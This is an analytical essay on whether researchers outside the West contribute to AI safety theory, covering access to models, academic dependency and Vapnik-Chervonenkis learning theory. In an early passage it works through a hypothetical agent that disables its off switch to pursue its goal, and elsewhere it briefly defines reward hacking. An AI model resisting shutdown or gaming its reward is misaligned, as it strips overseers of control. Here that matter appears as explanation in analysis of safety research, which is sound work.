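# Can non-Western regions contribute to AI safety theory, or only adopt AI models?

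## What counts as contributing to AI safety theory

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Its funding, its senior researchers and the most capable systems are concentrated in a few places, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A common view is that other regions only use what these places produce, with companies and ministries in Nairobi, Jakarta or São Paulo buying access to American models and researchers there applying safety methods developed in California. Even if these regions do rely on imported products, they may still contribute ideas. Judging whether they have requires knowing what counts as an idea in this field and what it would take for a region to have contributed one.

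A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, translate a letter and answer a question about chemistry. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, then adjust it with further training, called fine-tuning, partly so that it will refuse dangerous requests. Many keep the finished model on their own computers and sell access to it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, and so inspect and modify the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

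Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, those people can be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A model could satisfy its developer while failing a community the developer never considered.

The edges of the field are less settled. Before counting safety papers, *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the research-data project Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), notes that AI safety has no single authoritative definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simplest candidate, that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The paper argues that researchers may profess something like this, but in practice they often treat some work on harms as marginal to safety or outside it. This can exclude work from outside the West before anyone assesses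 its quality. For example, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts socioeconomic and environmental harms as safety problems alongside technical failures and existential risk, so a narrower definition would leave out part of the African work.

### Theory and the other kinds of safety work

Safety theory consists of concepts, formal results, explanatory models and problem statements about why AI systems are or are not safe. A standard example is the problem of corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or switch it off. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's catalogue of alignment problems, says this is difficult because an agent that optimises for a goal has instrumental reasons to resist shutdown.

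Suppose that an agent always picks the action that gives its goal the best chance of success, and that its operators are about to switch it off. It succeeds with probability *p* if left running and with a lower probability *q*, often zero, if switched off. Disabling the switch takes effort, which lowers its chance of success by *c*. The agent therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* − *c* is greater than *q*. If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0 and *c* is 0.05, the agent has a 0.85 chance of success if it resists and none if it complies. This result doesn't depend on anyone giving the agent a wish to survive, and it holds for a great many goals, including harmless ones. The argument covers a whole class of agents, and critics can attack its premises, for instance by denying that trained models choose actions this way. By contrast, a report that one chatbot ignored a stop command in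 seven out of a hundred trials is useful but does not count as theory.

Four other kinds of work surround theory, and each can produce some.

| Kind of work | What researchers do | Would add to theory | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study a model's internal workings | An account of how networks store several concepts in one unit | A detector that flags one sort of output in one model |
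| Training methods | Change what a model learns | An explanation of how fine-tuning alters a model's internal representations | Removing weapons-related text from one model's training data |
| Evaluation | Measure what models can do and how they fail | A framework that predicts abilities nobody has yet tested | A test of one model's skill at cyberattacks |
| Governance | Design laws, standards and institutions | An explanation of why competing companies test too little | A rule that companies must report incidents |

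Most of the technical examples follow the taxonomy in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which groups 105 sub-areas into 20 categories and deliberately excludes governance. Its theory category includes decision theory, formal verification (proving that a system meets a stated safety property) and embedded agency (the study of agents that must reason about a world they are part of).

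*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, draws the line differently. It classes a paper as theoretical if its main conclusions rest on analysis, proof, philosophical argument, a literature review or an untested conceptual framework, and as applied if they rest on data. This rule works for sorting papers but is poorly suited to judging who contributes ideas. A literature review counts as theoretical even if it contains no new idea, while a new explanation counts as applied if its authors tested it by experiment. It seems better to ask whether a piece of work offers something general about why systems are safe or unsafe, however its authors supported it.

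Formal theory is a small part of AI safety research everywhere. About 10% of the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, in a search that ended in November 2023, presented theoretical algorithms with proofs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 32 papers on the formal theory of corrigibility and 74 on decision theory, compared with 203 on the science of evaluations. Specialists don't rank formal theory first either. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate technical areas by importance and by how much progress $10 million would buy, and six of the ten most promising areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. However, some of the leading areas had only three raters, and the top-ranked area, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, is at least half theory. A region could therefore do a great deal for AI safety without adding to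 its theory.

### Consumers, adapters and co-creators

As a working definition, a consumer is a group that uses AI models and safety methods made elsewhere without changing them. An adapter tunes, translates or tests models locally, using concepts developed elsewhere. A co-creator produces concepts, results or research questions that researchers outside its region take up. A group can have different roles in different subjects. The roles are not ranked by usefulness. For example, a clinic that wants to run a chatbot in Amharic needs an adapter far more than it needs a co-creator.

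Public debate uses these words much more loosely. After the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) described the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, as "no longer merely consumers of AI", citing some $250 billion in investment pledges. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) reported that Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, claimed at the summit that India was contributing nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine their language models. Contributing here means supplying raw material, and Kant wanted the Global South to build its own models instead. India AI Summit DC Pre-Summit's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) uses "co-creating" for putting AI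 into operation. In 中国新闻网's *学者谈人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report, Vijay Prashad of the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research urges the Global South to become a user and driver of the technology, instead of only selling the copper and lithium that go into it. He treats being a user as an achievement, which is understandable given his point that some Kenyans have no electricity to charge a phone.

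These speakers reasonably have money, data and machines in mind, but those are not theory. India's government has announced eight home-built foundation models for the country's 22 recognised languages, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. A country that builds its own models is no longer only a consumer of them, but it could still take all its ideas about why those models are safe or unsafe from abroad.

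One can distinguish co-creators of AI safety theory from well-publicized adapters by asking where the research question came from, who controlled the design and authorship, and whether researchers elsewhere used the result.

Origin is the hardest of these to document because papers rarely record whose idea they began with. *Inteligencia Artificial para la conservación y uso sostenible de la biodiversidad* (2025), a Colombian discussion of AI in conservation, describes how local questions get lost in North–South collaborations. The Northern researchers' choice of methods prevails because of their universities' prestige and their access to funding, and Latin Americans risk becoming providers of data and annotations. This is testimony from people who know such projects, and nobody has measured how common the pattern is in AI safety.

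*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides control over AI evaluation into design authority (who decides what to test and how) and infrastructure authority (who controls the computers, data, money and model access). It then divides design authority into framework authority over the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and content authority over the tasks, data and languages supplied under those rules. Its main example is a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced models or represent their countries in safety work. Kenya's institute, which had started with annotation in the joint exercises, built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, annotated data in Kiswahili, and earned its staff co-authorship of the report. Singapore and the United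 Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

So Kenya had content authority and credit, but not authority over the framework. Adan and colleagues work from published documents, and Kenyan staff may have had more say than those documents show. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they also found that design authority without infrastructure authority led to partial independence at most. This limit should affect experiments more than proofs. Credit is not guaranteed either. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) warns, in its list of limitations rather than its findings, that a Southern partner may provide data and access to communities while the Northern partner keeps control of publication.

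Uptake means that researchers outside the region frame their own experiments with the result, extend it or argue against it. One citation in a list of forty is weak evidence of uptake. The test is also biased, because academic dependency, the reliance of one region's scholars on another's theories, funding, journals and recognition, can leave good work unread. A theory that nobody abroad has adopted may therefore still be true and important, and its makers have produced theory even though they have not become co-creators.

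A hypothetical university could take on all three roles in turn. Its students speak a language with little text on the internet. In the first year, the staff subscribe to a foreign model, use it for tutoring and trust its built-in refusals, which makes the university a consumer. In the second year, a lecturer translates an English test set of 500 dangerous requests and finds that the model refuses 475 of them in English but only 300 in the local language. The developer should hear about this, but it is still adaptation, because the list of harms and the idea of a refusal rate came from abroad, and the result concerns one model and one language. Odd behaviour like this is raw material, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* calls "vital data for theory".

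In the third year the lecturer asks why the model failed to refuse the 200 translated requests. Perhaps it barely understands the language and misses the danger. Or perhaps it understands well enough, but its safety training, mostly in English, tied refusal to features of English text that the translations lack. If the first explanation is right, the model's replies should be muddled, and if the second is right, they should be competent. The lecturer's group reads the replies and finds most of them competent. It then examines the internals of an open-weight model and finds that the signal that precedes a refusal in English stays weak in the local language, although the model represents the meaning of the request correctly. The group publishes the result, names the failure and predicts that it will recur in any language that the initial training covered well and the safety training left out.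 Laboratories in Lisbon and Toronto test the prediction on other languages and build on it.

The university is now a co-creator because the question came from a failure the lecturer saw at home, the group designed and authored the study, and outsiders used the result. If a London laboratory had posed the question, set the scoring rules and written the paper, with the lecturer as ninth author for the translations, the university would still be an adapter, even with its name on a theory paper.

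### Which regions, and whose researchers

"Non-Western" here means working at an institution outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with Israel as a disputed case. The label covers places that have little in common. China has its own developers of advanced models and large research universities. Tsinghua University ranked fifth among producers of AI safety papers in ETO's data, which run to 2023 and exclude work published only in Chinese. Singapore, Japan and South Korea are smaller but well-funded centres, each with a national safety institute. Singapore also helped lead the exercise in which Kenya followed rules set by others.

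Much of Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia has few resources of any kind, including computing power and model access. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They also wrote in 2025 that the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute, but Adan and colleagues describe Kenya's institute at work in the same year. Either the claim soon became outdated or Segun and colleagues did not count Kenya's institute as "dedicated".

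The groups also have different interests. Segun and colleagues treat both American and Chinese companies as outside powers whose cloud services and data centres could undermine African control over AI, and they cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centres on the continent. A safety theory developed in Beijing is therefore poor evidence about what researchers in Accra can do. India fits none of the groups neatly because it has low average incomes but also a state programme to build its own models.

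Individual researchers can be harder to place than countries. Suppose a Nigerian citizen takes a doctorate at Cambridge and joins a laboratory in Singapore. Her work could be assigned to a region with few resources by her nationality, to a Western university by her training, or to a well-funded smaller centre by her institution. The abstract of the paper by Segun and colleagues describes the authors as researchers and practitioners from Africa, yet four of the 25 give Oxford, Cambridge or Luxembourg as their university. Counting papers by the country of their authors' institutions would credit part of this one to Britain and Luxembourg. A researcher's listed institution can also change. The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues lists the computer scientist Andrew Yao under Tsinghua University, while *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), from July, lists him in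 the steering committee under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. This difference would affect a ranking of universities but not a count by country.

Institutional affiliation is still the most usable criterion. Authors list it on their papers, and it largely determines which computers, funds and colleagues they can draw on. But it credits emigrants' work to their host countries, and so understates what people who grew up and studied in Lagos or Hanoi have added to the field. It also counts an American on a two-year post in Singapore as non-Western.

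## Arguments for and against doing safety theory outside the main centres

Sceptics tend to argue that researchers in places like Nairobi or Jakarta lack access to the systems they would need to study, or would do more good with other work. Few claim outright that these researchers are incapable of safety theory. Supporters think that people far from California notice things that Californians miss. Well before chatbots, some sociologists and philosophers argued that scholars in poorer countries, however able, mostly supply data for other people's theories.

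### Access to frontier models

The argument from access runs as follows:

1. The best evidence about why AI systems are unsafe comes from studying frontier models closely.
2. Few groups outside the main centres can study these models closely.
3. Safety theory suffers when its authors cannot check it against the best evidence.
4. Therefore, researchers outside the main centres will fall behind in safety theory.

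Several writers agree that access to AI is narrow. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) describes a world in which a few countries with advanced capabilities have most of the access to AI and most of the say in its development. State safety institutes often test proprietary systems before public release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms*, very few countries from the Global South take part in the networks of these institutes.

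Grace Chege, a researcher at the African AI safety organisation ILINA, comes closest to making the whole argument. In Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, she reports that the alignment researcher Sienka Dounia met with scepticism when he asked developers for access to their models. She concludes that relying on whatever developers choose to share undermines Africans' ability to contribute meaningfully to safety research. But she is writing about safety research in general, and much of what she discusses is testing. Her conclusion applies to theory only if theory depends on the same access.

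"Access" to a model can mean several things. A person with a paid account can send text to a model and read the reply. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also record the activity of its internal units and change them. The developer's staff can see the training data, the versions saved partway through training, and models not yet released.

Formal theory needs none of this, because anyone can use pencil and paper to check the argument about why an agent would disable its off switch, or dispute its premises. For much of interpretability, downloaded weights are enough. A researcher who wants to explain how fine-tuning ties refusal to English needs a model that shows the effect, but not necessarily the newest or largest one.

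Open-weight research is cheaper than training a model but still costs money. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a computer that can run a 70-billion-parameter model at roughly $4,500 to $9,000. The largest open models need clusters that cost between $40,000 and $300,000 or more, even second-hand. The paper suggests quantisation, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 at 4 bits. Quantisation slightly alters the model, so anyone studying its internal mechanisms would have to check that a finding also holds for the original.

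Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) from a proprietary model could cost $6,000 per month, based on a price of $10 per million output tokens. That seems too high, since 50 million tokens at that price cost $500. Using that many every month would cost $6,000 over a year, though input text, failed runs and comparisons between models would add to the total.

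The argument from access is stronger for theory about properties that only the most capable systems have, or about how those properties form during training. If models begin to conceal their aims only above a certain level of ability, a researcher with a weaker open model could reason about why this might happen but couldn't observe it. Developers can also stop sharing. Chege notes that OpenAI retreated from its early openness and that the French company Mistral did the same in 2024. Lack of access hardly limits proofs, but it could keep outsiders from doing some of the empirical work that leads to new explanations. That would be a serious loss, because formal theory is a small part of the field everywhere.

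### Comparative advantage

Even researchers who could do theory might have better uses for their time:

1. Skilled safety researchers are scarce outside the main centres.
2. Compared with researchers in the main centres, they give up more applications, local testing or policy work for each piece of theory they produce.
3. Once someone has published a theory, every region can use it.
4. Therefore, a region with few researchers gains more by leaving theory to the main centres.

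Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a group should specialise in whatever it gives up least to produce, even if another group is better at everything. Suppose a London group can produce four theoretical results a year, four sets of safety tests in African languages, or any mix that adds up to four. A Nairobi group can produce one theoretical result or three sets of tests a year. Nairobi therefore gives up three sets of tests for each theoretical result, while London gives up only one.

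If both groups split their time equally, together they produce 2.5 theoretical results and 3.5 sets of tests. If the Nairobi group makes only tests and the London group makes the missing half set, they still produce 3.5 sets of tests, but the number of theoretical results rises to 3.5. The Nairobi group can also read London's results for free, which makes specialising more attractive than it would be in ordinary trade. However, it has no say in which problems the London group works on.

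Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says in BIIA's *Southeast Asia's AI edge lies in reading diverse risks* that Southeast Asian countries should not try to compete directly with the AI powers. He sees their advantage in understanding how AI risks affect people locally. Chege suggests that African researchers look for unmet needs in model evaluation, such as testing in languages other than English or simulating African conditions, and build expertise that developers would exchange for model access. *Why engaging with Global Majority AI policy matters* recommends policy work because few people do it in the Global South and even small interventions can shape a country's direction.

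None of these advocates recommends that a region leave theory to others. Ee and Kraprayoon, in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, also want Southeast Asian countries to build capacity for local AI research and development.

The best reply is that people get better at research by doing it, so a group's current output is a poor guide to what it could do later. Suppose the Nairobi group spent five years on theory and could then produce either four theoretical results a year or, as before, three sets of tests. It would give up three-quarters of a set of tests for each theoretical result, which is less than London gives up. By the same principle, Nairobi should then specialise in theory. The group would never find out whether this was possible if it only ever made tests.

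Influence also comes partly from doing the research. Kenya's institute earned credit in the 2025 joint testing exercise but gained no authority over the testing framework. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) argues that Africa needs its own expertise, both to deal with the risks and to take a more active part in international governance. The paper is about expertise in general, but people who have never built a safety framework will probably find it harder to tell when someone else's is wrong.

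However, a region that trains theorists may not keep them. Kathinka Sinha-Kerkhoff wrote in the introduction to Alatas's *Intellectual and Structural Challenges to Academic Dependency* (2008), a lecture on the social sciences, that in some regions of the South the best students who want academic careers invariably leave for Western universities. If AI safety follows this pattern, a university in Dhaka could pay for years of training, only for its graduates to publish their theory from London. The field would gain, but Dhaka might have benefited more from training evaluators who stayed.

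### Situated knowledge

The arguments so far treat distance from the main centres as a handicap. Some people think that it can also be a source of insight:

1. Safety theory rests on assumptions about users, languages, institutions and what counts as harm.
2. Most of the people who produce it live under a narrow range of conditions.
3. People who live under other conditions are better placed to see where the assumptions fail.
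4. Therefore, theory that comes only from the main centres will miss failures that outsiders could have pointed out.

A series of commentaries from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, states this position most fully. The commentaries use the term "Global Majority" for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. According to Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, the series aims to counter Western-centric assumptions in AI safety. Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Majority* has a similar purpose and traces prevailing ideas of AI's benefits and harms to assumptions specific to the Global North.

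In *A new writing series*, which introduced the Brookings commentaries, Okolo (2025) argues that the dominant discussion of AI safety reflects a distinctly Western view of knowledge and often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of present harms. Her most concrete evidence is that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) such as TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE favour knowledge of American law, politics and culture. She proposes adding tests such as the West African school-leaving examination and Thailand's medical licensing examination. She also calls for new theoretical frameworks that draw on several traditions of knowledge without giving up technical rigour.

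One contributor, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, asks for more than wider testing. In his commentary on Oceania, as Okolo describes it, he objects that current safety thinking there puts growth and control ahead of sustainability and sovereignty, and he proposes frameworks based on environmental justice and Indigenous control of data. Under such a framework, a model that never gave a dangerous answer could still be unsafe if its data centres strained an island's water or electricity supply.

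Okolo's essay offers little evidence about theory. She shows that some widely used tests are skewed towards American knowledge, but she doesn't identify an explanation of unsafe behaviour that Western researchers got wrong because of where they lived. Part of her complaint is that the field spends too much effort on speculative existential risks, but a researcher could accept or reject that view anywhere.

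The obvious objection is that a theorem holds wherever someone proves it. Ireri and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, make a detailed version of this objection. They ask whether there are distinctively African forms of misalignment, and break the training of a model into three parts:

- The optimisation method is the mathematical procedure that adjusts the model to score well on some measure. It can produce reward hacking, in which the model exploits loopholes in the measure instead of doing what its designers wanted. The mathematics is the same in Lagos and London.
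- The architecture is the structure of the model. It can favour some patterns over others and so contribute to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. African developers use the same architectures as everyone else.
- The data and the range of available choices determine what the model treats as the best output. These do differ between places, but Ireri and colleagues regard African data as one part of a general human distribution. A model that fails on them is showing a universal weakness in how models generalise.

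They conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose universal failures than to create new kinds of failure. This seems right for reward hacking. Their treatment of data is less convincing because it describes failures so generally that almost any failure counts as universal. A mistranslated proverb and a missed threat of ethnic violence can both be described as cases unlike the model's training data, but they might need quite different explanations. Statistics about human behaviour also cannot determine whose values should define the best output.

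The objection also doesn't rule out a more modest version of the argument. A theorem shows that a conclusion follows if certain premises hold, but its proof can't show that they hold in a particular hospital or ministry. People who work there may know that the premises don't hold.

Suppose a human reviewer checks every action an AI system proposes and catches each harmful one with probability *d*, independently of the others. If the system proposes *n* harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *dⁿ*. With *d* at 0.99 and *n* at 10, that is about 10%. Suppose also that the reviewer's internet connection works only a fraction *u* of the time, and that actions go ahead unreviewed when it is down. If outages are independent too, the chance becomes 1 − (*ud*)*ⁿ*. With *u* at 0.9, it is about 68%.

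The first formula is as true in rural Malawi as in London, but it would give Malawi's health ministry false confidence because it assumes that every action gets reviewed. Someone used to unreliable connections would be more likely to question that premise. If they then worked out how a safety guarantee weakens as oversight becomes intermittent, they would have added to safety theory, and the result would also apply to a ship in the North Atlantic.

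Definitions can improve in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI define the most serious economic harm in their safety policies as damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues propose 5% of a country's GDP instead. For an economy that produces $20 billion a year, that threshold would be $1 billion, while $200 billion would be ten years of output. People in larger economies could also see this problem, but researchers concerned with small economies proposed the change. Local knowledge can therefore contribute to theory through the choice of questions, premises and definitions, though these contributions need the same scrutiny as any others.

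### Academic dependency

If researchers outside the centres can see what others miss, one might expect them to turn it into theory. The sociology of academic dependency suggests why they often don't:

1. In worldwide research, scholars in a few powerful countries produce most of the theory, while scholars elsewhere supply data and cases or apply imported concepts.
2. The powerful countries' hold over journals, funding, training and recognition maintains this division, even when scholars elsewhere are able to do theory.
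3. AI safety has similarly dominant centres.
4. Therefore, researchers elsewhere will mostly supply data and cases to AI safety and import its theory.

The sociologist Syed Farid Alatas, then at the National University of Singapore, defines academic dependency as a condition in which some scholarly communities grow according to their own criteria, while others can grow only as a reflection of that growth. He is writing about the social sciences, and names the United States, Britain and France as their core. He describes three divisions of labour, in which scholars in the core do theory, study other countries and compare cases, while others do empirical work, study their own countries and describe single cases.

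Alatas also draws on his father, Syed Hussein Alatas, who wrote of the "captive mind", an uncritical, imitative way of thinking that takes its problems and methods from abroad. A present-day example might be a researcher in Manila who translates each new Californian benchmark into Tagalog without asking whether it measures the right thing.

The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji compared science with colonial trade. His *Recherche et extraversion* describes how Dahomey, as Benin was then called, exported palm oil and imported soap that French factories had made from it. It also exported geographical data and imported textbooks on its own geography that French institutes had written. The colony lacked laboratories just as it lacked factories, so it sent raw facts abroad for others to interpret. Hountondji admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a country that exports information,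 unlike one that exports gold, still has what it exported.

In *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans* (2008), Hountondji calls African research "extraverted", meaning that it answers questions posed elsewhere for readers elsewhere. He didn't think independence had solved this problem. Former colonies now had universities, but he likened these to car assembly plants, which work to a foreign design with foreign equipment. He says African scholars have mostly held "vertical" discussions with colleagues in the North instead of "horizontal" ones with each other. As an alternative, he points to German scholarship on Africa, in which researchers debate among themselves in German and leave outsiders to translate whatever interests them.

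Hountondji also regards an exclusive focus on local subjects as a sign of dependency. An African who studies only Africa is still following foreign priorities, he argues, because Europeans invented these regional specialisms for their own purposes. In his view, a scholar who stays inside them becomes a learned informant and leaves the theoretical models to others. Writing for outsiders, he says, also led African philosophers to overemphasise their originality (Radical Philosophy, 2025).

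This complicates the case for situated knowledge. If Western funders and conference organisers want "African perspectives", an African researcher might supply them for the same reason that an earlier generation supplied geographical data. Chege's suggestion that African researchers trade local expertise for model access is practical, but it could put them in the role Hountondji warned against. According to Africa Is Country's *Did dependency theorists really ignore culture?* (2022), Hountondji still wanted scholars to use local knowledge, but in autonomous research institutions where they would integrate it with contemporary science and test it critically.

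The strongest reply to the dependency theorists is that academic inequality reflects deeper divisions in the world. Fernanda Beigel attributes this view to the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka, whom she criticises, in Global Dialogue's *Academic Dependency* (2011). If so, poor countries produce little theory because they are poor, and they will produce more as they grow richer. Beigel answers that institutions, languages and publishing systems have effects of their own. She cites a 1988 study by Frederick Gareau, who found that 98.1% of the contributors to an international encyclopedia of the social sciences had North American or European affiliations. This figure shows how unequal the field was, but it doesn't separate the effects of dependency from those of poverty.

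Japan is a better test of whether wealth is enough to put a country at the core. Alatas notes that it is an economic power but very peripheral as a producer of social-science knowledge, which suggests that wealth is not enough.

What happened in sociology may not happen in AI safety. Beigel grants that individual scholars can win recognition by taking graduate degrees abroad and publishing in English, and that this has worked best in the natural sciences. Proofs and experiments on models resemble work in the natural sciences because a reader abroad can check them without knowing or trusting the author. A new account of what counts as harm is harder to check, so the author's reputation probably matters more. Dependency on the main centres may therefore be strongest in the parts of AI safety where local knowledge has most to offer.

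Alatas lists six kinds of dependence: on ideas, on the media that carry them, on educational technology, on aid for research and teaching, on investment in education, and on powerful countries' demand for scholars' skills. Four of these lead to fairly clear predictions about AI safety.

| Dependence on | Prediction for AI safety | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Researchers elsewhere mainly test and apply concepts from the centres | Researchers in the centres build on concepts that came from elsewhere |
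| Media of ideas | Regional work finds readers only through venues that the centres control | Debates start in regional venues and outsiders join them |
| Aid for research | Topics follow the priorities of foreign funders | Groups keep their own questions when their funders change |
| Demand for skills | The ablest theorists move to the centres | Theorists stay or return, and continue to do theory |

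Alatas and Hountondji describe a general pattern, so a single counterexample would not refute their account. Singapore, Japan and South Korea could provide better evidence, since they are outside the West but not short of money. If their researchers produce theory at about the same rate as those in Western countries with similar resources, and people elsewhere use it as readily, then money explains most of the gap and dependency adds little to the explanation. If they run excellent tests but still take their concepts from California, Alatas has the better explanation. China's output can show that a very large country is able to escape dependency, but it is weaker evidence that a small one could.

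Dependency theorists could explain away any result by treating work on a Western topic as a sign of dependency and work on a local topic as another. To avoid this, they have to decide in advance what would count as independence. One test, drawn from Hountondji's writings, is whether the researchers' questions come from their own society and whether they debate the answers with each other. Alatas offers a scale, at the lowest level of which scholars apply Western theory cautiously to local conditions. Higher up, they combine it with theories from their own and other non-Western societies. At the top, they apply non-Western theories to places outside their own region.

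The top of this scale is close to co-creation, which also requires people elsewhere to take up the ideas. Beigel suggests that this may be the hardest part. She reports that scholars in the periphery can build their own circuits and produce more of their own concepts, but have much more difficulty getting those concepts to circulate internationally.

### The factual claims in dispute

The four arguments turn on these claims, each of which could be false:

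- Important safety problems appear only in the newest closed models. If smaller or open-weight models show the same mechanisms, the argument from access loses most of its force.
- Researchers outside the main centres lack the computing power, money and model access for the kinds of theory that need them.
- Groups that concentrate on local testing or policy do more good than they would by attempting theory, even after several years of practice at it.
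- People who train as theorists in regions with few resources usually leave.
- Failures that people notice in other languages and institutions lead to new explanations, premises or definitions, and do not merely add examples to a known problem.
- Theorists outside the West have rarely changed how researchers in the main centres think, in AI safety or in other fields.
- Researchers outside the West produce a smaller share of safety theory than of other safety research, and this remains true in places with plenty of money.
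- Funders and collaborators in the main centres usually choose the questions that researchers elsewhere work on.

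## Historical cases of theory made outside the West

AI safety is too young for us to judge with much confidence whether outsiders can change thinking in its main centres, but computing and machine learning have longer records. Work from Moscow, Japan, Kanpur in India, and Beijing became standard in those fields. Moscow is in Europe, so calling it non-Western stretches the term, but Soviet researchers in the 1960s worked largely apart from Western universities, funders and journals.

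### Learning theory in Moscow

A learning program takes labelled examples, such as patients' records marked "ill" or "healthy", and picks a rule that fits them. In 1962, at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik, a doctoral student from Tashkent, and Alexey Chervonenkis, an engineer, began studying when such a rule would also work on new cases.

Some of their colleagues thought the law of large numbers had settled this. For any single rule, the share of errors in a large random sample comes close to the rule's true error rate, and they assumed this also held for whichever rule the program picked. But the program picks a rule because it did well on the sample, so the rule's error rate there can be lower than its true error rate. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, any one of them has less than a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right, but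 there is a 62% chance that somebody will. That person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next toss. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015) reports that he told one opponent that few people in Moscow had syphilis, but that looking for the best rule was like going to a venereal clinic.

The pair first solved the problem for a finite list of *N* rules, one of which is always right. A rule that errs in more than a fraction *κ* of cases has at most a (1 − *κ*)*ˡ* chance of labelling *l* random examples correctly. The chance that at least one such rule labels them all correctly is therefore at most *N*(1 − *κ*)*ˡ*. With 1,000 rules, a *κ* of 10% and 100 examples, this bound is about 2.7%. Doubling the number of rules doubles the bound, but seven more examples cancel the increase.

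This doesn't help if the rules are straight lines on a graph, because there are infinitely many lines. In July 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by counting the ways the rules could label a set of points, instead of counting the rules themselves. Two lines that split the points identically then counted only once. They also compared the training sample with a second sample of the same size, rather than with every possible future case, which left a finite number of points and so a finite number of labellings.

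The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. Suppose that each rule is a straight line in the plane, with red points on one side and blue points on the other:

- Three points at the corners of a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible colourings. In two of them all the points have the same colour, and a line that misses the triangle produces these. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can cut off that corner. Lines can therefore produce all eight.
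- Four points have 2⁴ = 16 possible colourings. If the points form a square, no line can separate red points at two opposite corners from blue points at the other two. This rules out two colourings and leaves 14. No other arrangement of four points does better.

The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. As the number of points grows, lines can produce an ever smaller share of the colourings. By a formula in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015), lines can produce at most 92 of the 1,024 colourings of ten points.

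Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a family of rules either can produce all 2*ˡ* labellings for some set of *l* points, however large *l* is, or can produce only a number of labellings that eventually grows no faster than a fixed power of *l*. If growth is that slow, a rule that fits a large enough sample will probably do well on new cases. A family that can produce every labelling can also fit noise, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the rule will do well on new cases.

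The theory needed little equipment. The institute had only analogue computers until 1964, and entering data into them was difficult. For an early recognition method, the researchers calculated the similarity between each pair of examples by hand, then set the computer's resistors to match. Gammerman and Vovk consider this reformulation an important step towards the support vector machine, a much later technique. This is limited evidence that working under local constraints can lead to useful ideas.

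Soviet mathematicians were the first to reject Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory. In 1966 the two submitted a short note to the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It reached Boris Gnedenko, a leading probability theorist, who told them that their work was not statistics and that neither he nor his students would take it up. The director of their institute sponsored the note the following year, and it appeared in 1968 with only the sponsor's details changed.

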